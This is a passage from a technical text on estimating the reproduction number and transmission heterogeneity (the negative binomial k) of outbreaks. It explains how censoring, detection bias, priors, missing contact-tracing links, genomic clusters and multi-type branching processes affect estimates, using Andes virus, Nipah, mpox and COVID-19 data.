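In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, Lloyd-Smith (2007) simulated 10,000 datasets for each of many combinations of R, k and sample size, then estimated k from each dataset. Estimates from ten patients were unreliable, especially when R was 1 or less. With 30 patients, the typical estimate was about right, but some were far too high. With 100 or more, estimates were accurate as long as k was no greater than 1. For most combinations, the 90% intervals contained the true k less than 90% of the time, and those that missed it were nearly always entirely above it.

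Large samples make estimates of k more precise. McKee and colleagues had counts for 9,591 COVID-19 patients and estimated k at 0.27, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.28. But the patients came from 259 studies in different places, so the estimate describes a mixture of settings, and k in a single town could be quite different.

### The average of a finished chain

In a finished chain that began with one introduction, everyone except the first patient is somebody's secondary case. If investigators have traced all n cases, they will have counted n − 1 secondary cases, and the mean offspring count must be (n − 1)/n. The Epuyén outbreak of Andes virus had 34 cases, so its mean is 33/34, or 0.97. It would also be 0.97 if each patient had infected five people until officials stopped all transmission, or if R had been 0.5 throughout and the chain had lasted so long by chance. (The ten patients can't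 be a complete chain of this kind, because they caused ten secondary cases and not nine.)

Forecasters who want R before control measures therefore have to separate early transmission from late transmission, as Martínez and colleagues did for Epuyén.

Another solution is to pool many introductions, including those that ended with the first patient. If m introductions led to n cases in all, the mean offspring count is 1 − m/n. *Transmission potential of Andes virus from human to human* (Nishiura and Amemiya, 2026) collects eight studies from Chile and Argentina with 339 introductions and 448 cases, which gives a mean of 1 − 339/448, or 0.24. The Epuyén outbreak came from one of the 339 introductions, and in 295 of the others the first patient infected nobody.

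### Patients who may still infect others

Recent patients pull down the average number of secondary cases unless forecasters leave them out. Forecasters must choose these patients by date, because leaving out everyone who has infected nobody so far also removes patients who will never infect anyone. For the ten patients, that would raise the mean from 1 to 3.3. This is one reason k rose so sharply when Taube and colleagues left out patients with no recorded secondary cases.

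Correcting the counts of recent patients wastes less data. Suppose 20 patients fell ill ten days ago, and 12 of their secondary cases have fallen ill so far. If 60% of secondary cases usually fall ill within ten days of their infector, the final number will be about 12/0.6, or 20, and R is about 1. For patients who fell ill on different dates, the estimate is

R ≈ secondary cases so far / sum of the patients' values of W

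where W is the share of a patient's secondary cases that should have appeared by now. To estimate k as well, forecasters can keep every patient in the likelihood and replace R with W × R for each one, leaving k unchanged.

In *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS*, Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues (2006) developed a version of this correction and tested it on the 1,755 SARS patients detected in Hong Kong in 2003. Two days after a group of patients fell ill, the estimate of their R was very uncertain. After five days, when about 20% of their secondary cases should have appeared, the estimates showed the trend in R well. After ten days, when about 70% should have appeared, they were close to final. Secondary cases of Andes virus take longer to appear. The intervals that Guo and colleagues estimated imply that 20% should have appeared after about 16 days and 70% after about 25.

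Correcting for secondary cases that have not yet appeared requires knowing the time between a case and the cases it causes. Uncorrected intervals from a growing outbreak are too short, so forecasters who use them will overestimate the share of secondary cases that have already appeared and correct too little. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019) show in *Estimation in emerging epidemics* that this error and several related ones all lead to underestimates of R0.

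It also amplifies chance variation when W is small. If only 5% of ten patients' secondary cases are expected to have appeared so far, each one that has appeared adds 2 to the estimate of R. Analysts may therefore set a minimum. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), which reanalyses the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea, gives estimates only for groups of patients with at least half of their secondary cases observable. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* instead adjusts the likelihood of each cluster's size to allow for infections cut off by the reporting date.

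### Officials notice the outbreaks that start badly

Early estimates of R also tend to be too high, because officials are less likely to hear of an introduction that ends with its first patient. Suppose that R is 0.5, k is 1, and officials investigate only when the first patient has infected at least three people. This happens in one introduction out of 27, and in those the first patient infects 3.5 people on average, seven times the true R.

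Lloyd-Smith tested this effect by simulating outbreaks and discarding those that died out before reaching a chosen size. When the true R was 0.5, the typical estimate was above 1 for every combination of k and sample size that produced enough outbreaks to test. When R was 3, the bias was very small because most outbreaks that grow large at that R do so without unusual luck. Estimates of k were as good as those from ordinary samples or slightly better, because surviving outbreaks tend to include the large counts that small samples usually lack.

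Methods that use daily case numbers instead of offspring counts have the same problem. Rebuli (2018) notes that they often don't account for the chance that an outbreak fades out at the start. Analysts also overestimate R if they count imported cases as local transmission, or if the outbreak began in a group with unusually high transmission, such as hospital patients and staff.

If forecasters know how officials detect outbreaks, they can divide the likelihood by the probability of detection. In the example above, if the first patient infected four people, the correction lowers the estimate of R from 4 to 1. Every outbreak that officials investigate has at least three secondary cases, so only the number above three is informative. In practice nobody knows the threshold exactly. Forecasters could instead leave out the cluster that raised the alarm and count only patients who fell ill afterwards,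 but by then people have become more careful, so the result is closer to R under control measures.

Choosing which part of an outbreak to analyse can introduce a similar bias. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* attributes 104 secondary cases to 27 South Korean MERS patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May 2015. If R had been 1 or less, the probability of so many would be one in 100,000 with k = 0.25 and about one in 600 with k = 0.1. This is strong evidence that R was above 1 for these patients. But they include three of the outbreak's five superspreaders, and choosing those dates because the superspreaders fell ill then would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

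### Using past outbreaks as a prior

Forecasters usually know something about the disease before the first counts arrive. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of R and k, and multiply it by the likelihood. Rescaling the product so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, which combines the prior knowledge with the counts. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

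For R, a prior can work like a group of extra patients. Suppose 40 patients in a past outbreak caused 20 secondary cases, and we now observe the ten patients with their ten secondary cases. If we treat all 50 as equally informative, R is 30/50, or 0.6. If we think a past patient tells us only a quarter as much as a current one, the past outbreak counts as ten patients with five secondary cases, and R is 15/20, or 0.75. (This is exact for Poisson offspring with a gamma prior, and only a rough guide when transmission is uneven.)

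With only ten counts, the estimate of k depends heavily on the prior. If we fix R at 1 and use an exponential prior for k with a mean of 1, the 95% credible interval is about 0.06 to 1.5. With a mean of 0.2, it is about 0.04 to 0.6. Craddock, Spencer and Didelot (2025) used this second prior to fit models to daily case numbers in *A Bayesian Modelling Framework with Model Comparison for Epidemics with Super-Spreading*. They describe their priors as mostly weakly informative, but this one implies a probability of more than 99% that k is below 1 before any data are included.

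Very vague priors can also make estimates overconfident. Cauchemez and colleagues used one with almost no weight, so if no secondary cases had appeared for a few days, their method estimated an R of zero for recent patients, with an interval of zero width. A prior with even as much weight as data from one or two patients would have prevented this.

If there have been several past outbreaks, forecasters can use a *hierarchical model* to estimate how much weight to give them. In this model, each outbreak has its own R, drawn from a shared distribution. The more similar R was across past outbreaks, the narrower this distribution is, and the more it limits the plausible values of R in a new one.

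### Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India

Kim and colleagues fitted such a model to the 323 Nipah cases mentioned in the first section, which they collected from 27 published sources. The cases came from 67 outbreaks, 54 in Bangladesh and 13 in India. In the model, the logarithm of each outbreak's R follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and all patients share a single k.

The median R was 0.43 (95% credible interval 0.26 to 0.75) and k was 0.04 (0.03 to 0.06). With these values, about 91% of patients infect nobody. Only 21 outbreaks had documented spread between people, and in 17 of those it stopped after one generation. The longest chain, in Faridpur, Bangladesh, in 2004, had four generations after the first patient.

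The team used three sets of priors, one weakly informative and two that drew on existing knowledge of the disease. The pooled estimates of R and k changed little between them. For India alone, the median R was 0.47 (0.22 to 0.98) with one of the informed priors and 0.48 with the other, but 0.84 (0.30 to 3.04) with the weak one, so the Indian data can't rule out an R above 1 without an informed prior. For Bangladesh, R ranged only from 0.35 to 0.42, and k was stable in both countries.

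R also depended on which cases the team included. It was 0.55 with only the 21 outbreaks that spread between people. For Bangladesh, it fell from 0.35 to 0.24 when the team added 137 cases from national surveillance that had no published investigation and assumed that none of them had infected anyone. In every version of the analysis, R stayed below 1 and k below 0.2.

The least certain number is σ, which matters most for the next outbreak. The estimate was 0.28 (interval 0.01 to 1.00) and depended strongly on the prior. If the median R is 0.43 and σ is 0.28, the chance that a new outbreak has an R above 1 is about one in 800. If σ is 1, it is one in five. Even with 67 outbreaks, σ remained uncertain because 40 of them had only one patient, and a single offspring count contains almost no information about an outbreak's R.

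### When a past outbreak is a fair guide

Using the same virus isn't enough, as three estimates for Andes virus show.

| Data | R (95% interval) | k |
|---|---|---|
| Epuyén before control measures (Marziano and colleagues) | 2.12 (1.24–3.35) | 0.32 |
| 88 case clusters in Argentina (Guo and colleagues) | 0.74 (0.28–1.29) | 0.64 |
| 339 introductions in Chile and Argentina (Nishiura and Amemiya) | 0.24 (0.18–0.34) | 0.14 |

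Much of the difference comes from which introductions the researchers included. In the Argentine clusters, 57% of first patients infected nobody, compared with 87% in the largest dataset. Guo and colleagues accepted only studies with detailed contact histories and genetic evidence of spread between people, and investigators have more reason to collect such evidence when there is a cluster. Nishiura and Amemiya think even 0.24 may be too high, because lone cases are more likely to go unnoticed.

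Marziano and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend critically on one outbreak, Epuyén, but consider it the most reliable evidence available. It is the best documented partly because it was the largest, so it is a poor prior for a typical introduction. It is more useful as a bad case to plan for, or as a guide to an outbreak already known to involve a crowded gathering.

The setting may also explain part of the difference. *Reproduction numbers of Andes virus vary according to social setting* (Amemiya and Nishiura, 2026) estimated an R of 0.13 in households, 0.33 in hospitals and 2.17 elsewhere, including parties, car journeys and a cruise ship. The last estimate is based on seven patients and has an interval of 0.37 to 6.90. Nobody records the parties at which a patient infected no one, so Amemiya and Nishiura had to infer the number of zeros in each setting from the other counts,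 assuming the same k everywhere. Their data also included the 2026 ship outbreak, so a forecaster who used their estimates as a prior for that outbreak would count the same cases twice.

Control measures also affect how large an outbreak becomes. Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, caused only 116 confirmed and probable cases in its first known outbreak, in Uganda in 2007. Early reports of the 2026 outbreak already included more than 600 suspected cases. In *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007*, de Padua and Akhmetzhanov (2026) reanalysed the weekly case numbers from 2007 and estimated an R of 1.55 (1.02 to 2.36) before control measures and 0.50 (0.17 to 1.15) afterwards. A forecaster who relied on the size of the 2007 outbreak would have badly underestimated the 2026 one. The R of 1.55 is a better guide, since an outbreak with that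 R can grow very large if control measures start late.

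## Estimating it when links between cases are missing or wrong

Most offspring counts come from contact tracing, so they depend on the same interviews and overworked tracers that make contact data unreliable. This is the most serious objection to forecasting from these counts. However, some kinds of missing links distort the counts in a predictable way, and forecasters can also estimate R and k from data that contain no links.

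Confirmed case counts can miss most infections. In *Hidden Burden of a Measles Outbreak Revealed by Genomic and Transmission Models*, Marye, Toth and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of an outbreak that began on the Utah–Arizona border in August 2025, once from virus genomes and once from a simulation of the affected community. By these estimates, the 585 confirmed cases were between 21% and 33% of all infections. Some people with symptoms never saw a doctor, so tracers had no reason to interview them.

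### Links missing at random

Suppose investigators link each secondary case to its infector with probability q, whoever the infector is. (Earlier formulas used q for the extinction probability, which is unrelated.) In the generating function, each linked case contributes a factor of s and each unlinked case a factor of 1, so 1 − q + qs takes the place of s:

G(1 − q + qs) = (1 + qR(1 − s)/k)^(−k)

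This is the generating function of a negative binomial distribution with mean qR and the same k, so missing links change the recorded counts in the same way that masks would change the real ones. Random gaps multiply every patient's expected count by the same number, so they don't change the proportional differences between patients, which k measures. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* (Tran-Kiem and Bedford, 2024) proves the same result for a different kind of thinning, discussed below.

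Missing links badly distort estimates of R. If R is 1.5 and investigators find one link in five, the observed mean number of secondary cases is 0.3, and a growing outbreak looks as if it is dying out. With a k of 0.3, each introduction has about a 17% chance of starting a lasting epidemic, but a forecaster who took the counts at face value would put that chance at zero.

Dividing the observed mean by q corrects the error, and the share of new cases with a known infector is an estimate of q. Suppose 100 patients fell ill in one generation and 150 in the next, and investigators linked 30 of the 150 to one of the 100. The observed mean is 0.3, the share with a known infector is 20%, and the corrected R is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The 30 links cancel out, leaving 150/100, so the estimate of R comes entirely from the growth in cases, and the links are useful only for estimating k. The result also holds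 if health services miss some cases altogether, provided they miss the same share in both generations and investigators exclude imported cases from the 150.

### Links missing in a pattern

In real outbreaks, links between cases are rarely missing at random. The table shows what investigators would observe if the true R were 1.5 and the true k were 0.3. The k values come from matching the variance of the counts, the quick method described in the previous section.

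| What investigators record | Mean offspring count | Apparent k |
|---|---|---|
| Every secondary case of every patient | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| One secondary case in five, at random | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All secondary cases of one patient in five, and zero for everyone else | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| All secondary cases, but only for patients who infected somebody | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| One secondary case in five, and only for patients with at least one link | 1.6 | None: more even than Poisson |
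| Every secondary case, but half of them under a patient picked at random | 1.5 | 1.2 |

If tracers interview only some patients and the database shows zero secondary cases for the rest, transmission looks far more uneven than it is. Taube and colleagues' estimates for SARS show how large this effect can be.

Tracers may instead miss the largest clusters, for example because guests at a crowded event don't know one another. An analysis of traced COVID-19 patients in Shenzhen, China, gave an R of 0.4 and a k of 0.58. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, which put k at about 0.1, suggests that the Shenzhen data came from pairs with a clear link and may have missed superspreading, which would make R too low and k too high.

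The opposite bias, an overestimate of R, occurs when investigators know of an infector only because that person infected somebody. People who infected nobody are then missing from the data, and in the example the mean rises from 1.5 to 3.6. It rises further if investigators start from a random case and look for its source, because a patient who infected ten people has ten chances of being found. The average infector found this way has 1 + R + R/k secondary cases, which is 7.5 here. Backward tracing, as this is called, is therefore a good way to find superspreaders but a poor way to sample offspring counts. *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission* (Endo, Leclerc and colleagues, 2021) examines its use against COVID-19.

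If the only problem is that cases who infected no one are missing from the data, forecasters can fit a truncated distribution, which divides each P(j) by the probability of infecting at least one person. *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* reviews 45 estimates of k for COVID-19, only some of which come from truncated distributions. The estimates range from 0.009 to 4.998.

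Errors can also cancel. In the fifth row of the table, investigators miss four links in five and leave out everyone without a link, yet the mean of 1.6 is almost correct. The counts contain no sign of superspreading, however, and a forecaster who checked only R would not notice this error.

Surveillance is also more likely to detect large clusters than small ones. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated a system in which clinics detect each case with some probability, and teams then look for further cases in those cases' chains. If the teams do little, investigators see only fragments of chains and underestimate R. If the clinics detect few cases but the teams are thorough, investigators see nearly all of most large chains but miss many small ones, so they overestimate R. For example, if R is 0.5, k is 0.3 and clinics detect one case in five, the estimate of R from the average chain size would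 be 0.28 without follow-up and 0.73 with perfect follow-up.

Assigning a case to the wrong infector doesn't change the mean if both patients are in the data, because the case still counts once, but it does change k. One of the ten patients in the first section infected seven people. If investigators wrongly assigned three of those seven to patients who had infected nobody, k would rise from 0.26 to 1.8. If they instead attributed all ten secondary cases to the known superspreader, k would fall to 0.11. Random mistakes make transmission look more even, while habitually attributing cases to the most conspicuous patient makes it look more uneven.

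### Outbreak sizes instead of links

Forecasters can avoid these problems, and acquire others, by using data that don't record who infected whom.

| Data | Also needed | Assumption about missed cases | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of finished transmission chains | Number of introductions | Investigators found nearly every case | Estimate of R is always below 1 |
| Imported and local cases in each country | Whether each outbreak has ended | Countries report cases equally well | Little information on how high R could be |
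| Sizes of clusters of identical virus genomes | Chance that a mutation separates infector and infected | Laboratories sequence a known, random share of infections | R must be below a limit set by the mutation rate |
| Daily case numbers | Generation interval | Health services report every infection | Irregular reporting looks like superspreading |

Chain sizes help estimate k because uneven transmission produces many single cases and a few large chains, with little in between. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith fitted the outbreak-size formula from an earlier section to 209 monkeypox cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the 1980s. Investigators had also traced links between cases, so the researchers could estimate R and k separately from the chain sizes and from the links. R was 0.30 either way, with the same 90% interval of 0.22 to 0.40. The estimate of k was 0.36 (0.16 to 1.47) from the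 sizes and 0.33 (0.19 to 0.64) from the links.

The links therefore made the estimate of k more precise but did not improve the estimate of R. In further simulations, chain sizes were almost as good as traced links for detecting a change in R. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith conclude that a surveillance programme with limited staff would learn more about R by recording the sizes of more chains than by tracing a few in detail.

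The method still requires investigators to know how many cases in each cluster came from animals or from elsewhere. Of the 125 monkeypox clusters, 19 contained more than one such introduction. The researchers added up the probabilities of every possible way to divide each of these clusters into chains. Treating each cluster as one chain would have raised the estimate of R from 0.30 to 0.40 and made transmission look more even. *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* handles a chain with two primary cases in the Chinese city of Tianjin in the same way, and also estimates the most likely division. But even a trained team may be unable to count the introductions, because a mother who falls ill, for example, may have caught monkeypox from the child she nursed or from the infected meat they both handled.

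Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that the estimates were fairly reliable if surveillance detected at least 80% of cases. Below that, the estimate of k tends to be too high because single cases are the easiest to miss, so a small estimate is more trustworthy than a large one. A more basic limit is that the estimate of R, 1 − m/n from the previous section, is always below 1. Its interval can extend above 1, but chains that have all ended are weak evidence about a disease that might grow.

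The COVID-19 study of outbreaks outside China relaxes this limit by including outbreaks that were still going on. It used the numbers of imported and local cases in 43 countries from a WHO report of 27 February 2020. South Korea had 17 imported cases and 605 known local ones, while Kuwait had 43 imported cases and no known local ones. For each country, the researchers calculated the probability that its imported cases would lead to an outbreak of the observed size. If a country had confirmed a case in the past seven days, they treated its current total as a minimum for the outbreak's final size.

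Kuwait's outbreak size was treated as a minimum, so it had no influence on the result, because 43 imported cases are certain to produce an outbreak of at least 43. The evidence for a small dispersion parameter k comes from seven countries whose outbreaks seemed to be over. They had 19 imported cases between them, and every chain of transmission had ended. With an R0 of 2.5, the chance of all 19 chains ending is about 6% if k is 0.1 and practically zero if the number of secondary cases per person follows a Poisson distribution.

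The chains may also have ended because of quarantine and isolation. If these measures pushed R below 1 in the seven countries, every chain would have ended whatever the value of k. The researchers tried a lower R for imported cases, which raised their estimate of k only slightly, but they did not let local transmission differ between countries. Their simulations suggested that under-reporting was unlikely to make k look too small. They had to leave out cases of unknown origin, which made up 1,144 of South Korea's 1,766 cases.

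The outbreak sizes gave little information about how high R0 was. When R0 was estimated together with k, its interval ran from 1.4 to 12, and the upper end was almost the same as in the prior. With a small k, most patients infect nobody even if R0 is very high, so outbreak sizes hardly distinguish an R0 of 4 from one of 10.

### Genomes and daily case counts

Genomes can replace traced links as well as help check them, as they did in the Andes virus outbreaks. Patients in one chain whose viruses have not mutated form a cluster with identical genomes. If a secondary case has the same genome as its infector with probability p, the thinning formula applies with p in place of q, so the number of secondary cases with an identical genome follows a negative binomial distribution with mean pR and the same k. Replacing R with pR in the outbreak-size formula then gives the cluster sizes.

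Tran-Kiem and Bedford estimate R and k from the cluster sizes, p and the share of infections that laboratories have sequenced. Because mutations cut a long chain into short pieces, the method can work even while an outbreak is growing, as long as R is below 1/p. That limit is above 3 for SARS (p is about 27%), 1.96 for Ebola (about 51%) and 1.22 for H3N2 influenza (82%). When the researchers simulated outbreaks with R above the limit, their estimate of R stayed at the limit and their estimate of k was too high.

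Below the limit, the method gave plausible results. For MERS, 174 genomes formed 140 clusters, of which 121 had one member. Assuming that health services detected every infection, the method estimated R at 0.57 (0.46 to 0.70) and k at 0.14 (0.04 to 0.46). Assuming they detected half, it estimated R at 0.65 and k at 0.09. These intervals were narrower than those from the sizes of traced clusters, probably because the mutations had produced more clusters to analyse. For COVID-19 in New Zealand in 2020 and 2021, k was 0.63 (0.34 to 1.56). For a measles outbreak in Italy with only 30 genomes, k was 0.04, but the interval ran from 0.003 to 0.45. *Estimating Re and overdispersion in secondary cases* (Hodcroft, Wohlfender and colleagues, 2025) also uses clusters of identical genomes to study COVID-19.

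In the Italian outbreak, genomes also added to the interviews by showing that one reported cluster contained two genetically distinct groups. Treating it as a single chain would have made R too high. But genomic data can also wrongly merge cases into one cluster if two travellers import the same version of a virus.

Estimating R from clusters of identical genomes has little advantage over using ordinary chain sizes when the virus rarely mutates. In the Epuyén outbreak of Andes virus, about 21 of the 27 genomes were identical, so the probability p that a case had the same genome as its infector was probably around three-quarters, which would make the highest R the method could estimate around 1.3. The method could not have measured the R of 2.12 from before control measures.

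Contact tracing can also distort genome data. If laboratories receive samples mainly from people tracers found, related cases are more likely to be sequenced together, and large clusters are over-represented. Zhukova and Gascuel (2025), in *Accounting for contact tracing in epidemiological birth-death models*, studied a related method that uses the whole family tree of a virus. When they simulated epidemics with contact tracing and analysed them as if patients had been sampled independently, they overestimated how quickly patients stopped being infectious. They also found signs of tracing in real HIV data from Zurich and the United Kingdom.

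Daily counts of new cases are the most widely available data. Craddock and colleagues calculate how many new cases to expect each day from the earlier cases, R0 and the distribution of generation intervals. They estimate k from how widely the actual counts scatter around the expected ones. They compare a model without superspreading with four that include it. In two of the four, superspreading happens at events, so many infections appear on the same day. In the other two, some individuals are unusually infectious, and their secondary cases are spread over several days.

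Craddock and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics from each model. Their method identified the right model in 99% of the epidemics without superspreading, in 93% and 97% of those with superspreading events, and in only 67% and 63% of those with superspreading individuals. They then analysed two COVID-19 outbreaks in New Zealand, one of which included a wedding linked to 87 infections, and estimated k at 0.32 (0.11 to 0.57) and 0.41 (0.17 to 0.70). An earlier study of contact tracing in New Zealand had found 0.29 (0.10 to 0.51).

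The agreement is encouraging, but the intervals are wide, and the prior had already made a k above 1 very unlikely. The researchers tested the estimates of k only on simulated epidemics with k of 0.2 or less. A laboratory that clears a backlog once a week would produce the same spikes in case counts as superspreading at a series of weddings. *Quantifying transmission heterogeneity using both pathogen phylogenies and incidence time series* reports that using only the virus's family tree gave the most accurate estimates of k, which also suggests that case counts are a weak source of information about k.

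The models assume that every infection is reported. If health services report a constant, random share d of infections, daily case numbers still give about the right R0, because the expected number of new cases and the number of earlier cases shrink in the same proportion. The estimate of k rises to about k/d, because the same scatter seems to come from fewer patients. With one infection in five reported, a true k of 0.3 would look like 1.5. Randomly missing links in traced counts have the opposite effect, making the estimate of R too low but leaving k right.

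### Mpox and the people nobody diagnosed

These corrections all assume that undetected patients transmit as much as detected ones. Official guidance is close to the opposite assumption, that people without a diagnosis transmit little or nothing. Lewnard, Paredes and colleagues (2026) tested this opposite assumption in *Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men* by asking how small k would have to be if it were true.

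Researchers followed 7,930 men in Los Angeles in 2024, and 15 were diagnosed with mpox during the study. They also tested leftover swabs that 1,054 of the men had given for routine screening for other infections. Six of these men had the virus, and none of the six had sought care for mpox symptoms. After adjusting for how long people shed the virus and for differences between the men who gave swabs and those who did not, the researchers estimated that only one infection in 33 was diagnosed (interval 16 to 68). An estimate based on genomes from Los Angeles County was similar, at one in 28, but it assumes that k is 0.3. With a k of 0.1, it would imply about two and a half times as many infections.

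If only diagnosed people transmitted, 97% of infected people would infect nobody. Transmission would be least uneven if the other 3% each infected the same number of people, 33 times R, but k would still be only about 0.03. Lewnard and colleagues report a maximum between 0.047 and 0.082, depending on R, because they define k as (R + R²) divided by the variance instead of using the usual definition. Both figures are far below the 0.30 to 0.32 that earlier genome studies estimated for this outbreak. Lewnard and colleagues therefore conclude that undiagnosed people must transmit.

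One study estimated the smallest share of transmission that undiagnosed people could cause by drawing offspring counts from a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.3 and assigning all the largest counts to diagnosed patients. Undiagnosed people still caused at least 31% to 44% of transmission. A direct calculation with the usual definition of k gives a higher minimum of about 71%, because with R = 1 and k = 0.3, the 3% of patients with the most secondary cases cause only about 29% of transmission.

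The study's abstract gives a range of 61% to 97% under more realistic assumptions, but these percentages contain little information about k because they depend almost entirely on how much more infectious the researchers assumed diagnosed people to be. If one person in 33 has a diagnosis and is 20 times as infectious as each of the others, diagnosed people cause 20/(20 + 32), or 38%, of transmission, and undiagnosed people cause the other 62%. If diagnosed people are only twice as infectious, undiagnosed people cause 94%.

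The weakest step is the k of 0.3, because it comes from the genomes of diagnosed people. Genome methods usually treat sequenced patients as a random sample of all infected people, which would be wrong if diagnosed people transmitted much more than others. But other evidence also points to hidden transmission. In earlier studies that tested people regardless of symptoms, laboratories grew live virus from the swabs of 8 of 11 people who tested positive. Between 67% and 85% of mpox patients knew of no contact with anyone who had the disease or similar symptoms, and more than 90% had no link to an earlier case.

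With so few diagnoses, a forecaster also can't tell from case numbers when an outbreak has ended. If one infection in 33 leads to a diagnosis, there is an even chance that 23 infections will produce no diagnosed cases. WHO's standard for eliminating mpox is three months without a locally acquired case. In simulations with an R of 1.1, there was a 4.5% chance that transmission had stopped when an outbreak had at least 25 reported cases followed by three months with none.

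## Multi-type branching processes

The mpox calculations divided infected people into diagnosed and undiagnosed, who could infect different numbers of others. A multi-type branching process builds such differences into the forecast by giving each case a *type*, such as hospital or community, isolated or not, or few contacts or many. A 2026 model of the Andes virus cases from the MV Hondius uses countries as types. Each type has its own offspring distribution, which covers both the number and the types of new cases, such as two hospital cases and one community case.

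Types also account for the tendency of infections to stay in the setting where they began. A nurse who catches a virus on a ward is likely to pass it on there, and the next case is then on the same crowded ward.

### The matrix of means

The most important inputs are the mean numbers of type j cases that a type i case causes, usually written M_ij, which form a square matrix M. For example, if an infection spreads in a town and its hospital, the two types could be hospital cases, meaning people who caught it in the hospital, and town cases, meaning everyone else who caught it. One entry of M is then the mean number of town cases that a hospital case causes.

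| | New hospital cases | New community cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital case causes, on average | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Each community case causes, on average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

One hospital case is expected to cause 1.2 hospital cases and 0.4 community cases in the next generation, and one community case is expected to cause 0.3 hospital cases and 0.5 community cases. Starting from one hospital case, we expect 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.56 hospital cases and 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 community cases in the second generation. Repeating the calculation gives the expected counts for later generations.

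| Generation | Expected cases if the first case is in hospital | Expected cases if the first case is in the community |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 4.09 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 5.50 | 1.96 |

In the first generation the two columns grow by factors of 1.6 and 0.8. By the fifth, both grow by 1.34, because the mix of cases has settled at about 68% hospital and 32% community whichever type came first. Mathematicians call this long-run factor the largest *eigenvalue* of the matrix. For two types it is

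growth = ½ × (M_11 + M_22 + √((M_11 − M_22)² + 4 M_12 M_21))

which here is ½ × (1.7 + √0.97), or 1.34. It takes the place of R, and an outbreak can grow indefinitely only if it is above 1.

An early offspring count can therefore mislead in either direction. Investigators who traced only hospital cases would estimate an R of 1.6 and expect about ten cases in generation 5, but the true expected number after one hospital case is 5.5. Investigators who traced only community cases would estimate an R of 0.8 and conclude that the outbreak was dying out. Doctors are more likely to notice and test an unusual illness in a hospital than at home, so overestimating R is probably the more common error.

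The matrix also helps to choose control measures. Halving transmission within the hospital lowers that entry of the matrix from 1.2 to 0.6 and the growth factor to 0.9, so the outbreak ends. Stopping all transmission within the community lowers the growth factor only to 1.29.

*Empirical Estimation of R0 for Unknown Transmission Functions*, on chronic wasting disease in Alberta, has a more extreme example. An infected male infects two males, and an infected female infects four males and three females. If the first case is female, the next three generations have 7, 29 and 103 cases. The growth factor starts at 7, is still about 3.6 in the third generation, and approaches 3, although neither sex causes three cases in total. If the first case is male, no female is ever infected, and cases double every generation.

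These factors are per generation, and generations may be longer in one setting than another. *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* therefore gives each group its own distribution of generation intervals when relating the matrix to daily case numbers.

### Extinction probabilities by type

A single-type chain has one extinction probability, the smallest solution of q = G(q). With several types there is one for each type of first case, and together they form a vector. Let h be the probability that a chain dies out if it starts with a hospital case, and c the probability if it starts with a community case. If offspring counts are negative binomial, and an unusually infectious patient causes proportionally more cases of both types, then

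h = (1 + (1.2(1 − h) + 0.4(1 − c))/k)^(−k)

c = (1 + (0.3(1 − h) + 0.5(1 − c))/k)^(−k)

Starting with h = c = 0 and applying both equations repeatedly gives the answer, as in the single-type case. Okada and Nishiura (2026) give the general rule in *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes*. Extinction is certain for every type if the largest eigenvalue is 1 or less, except in artificial cases where patients always cause exactly one new case. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1 and every type can eventually lead to every other, extinction is uncertain for every type. In the example of males and females, chains from either sex can grow. But if each male infected half a male on average and no females, a chain starting with a male would be certain to end, while one starting with a female might not.

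For the town and its hospital, the chance that one introduction starts a lasting epidemic is as follows.

| Offspring distribution | First case in hospital | First case in the community | Single-type model with R = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 50% | 23% | 46% |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 28% | 13% | 26% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.3 | 14% | 6% | 12% |

In every row, a case introduced into the hospital is more than twice as likely to start a large outbreak as one introduced into the community. The single-type model approximates this probability well for a hospital case but poorly for a community case. Extinction probabilities for independent cases multiply as before, so with k = 0.3, the probability that all chains die out is 42% for five hospital cases and two community cases, and 54% for two hospital cases and five community cases. The single-type model gives 40% for seven cases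 in any mix of settings.

*Indication of demographic and epidemiological data on early-stage risks* (2026) proves that, when R0 is above 1 in a model with several age groups, the probability of a minor outbreak depends on the first case's group but not on whether that person is still incubating the infection or already infectious. *Assortativity and the Probability of Epidemic Extinction* uses the same kind of model for the 2009 influenza pandemic, with children and adults as the types. Assortativity is the tendency of people to infect others of their own type. It is quite strong in the hospital example, where 75% of the people infected by hospital cases are hospital cases too, compared with 38% of those infected by community cases.

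### More means than the data can support

The mean matrix of a branching process with m types has m² entries, so two types require four estimates and five types require 25. Early in an outbreak, there may be only a few dozen cases to estimate them from.

Suppose investigators have traced every secondary case of 20 hospital patients and 10 community patients. They can estimate each mean by dividing the number of links of that kind by the number of patients of the infector's type. In the example, they would find about three hospital cases infected by the 10 community patients, which gives the correct mean of 0.3. With k = 0.3, however, the standard error is 0.24, nearly as large as the estimate.

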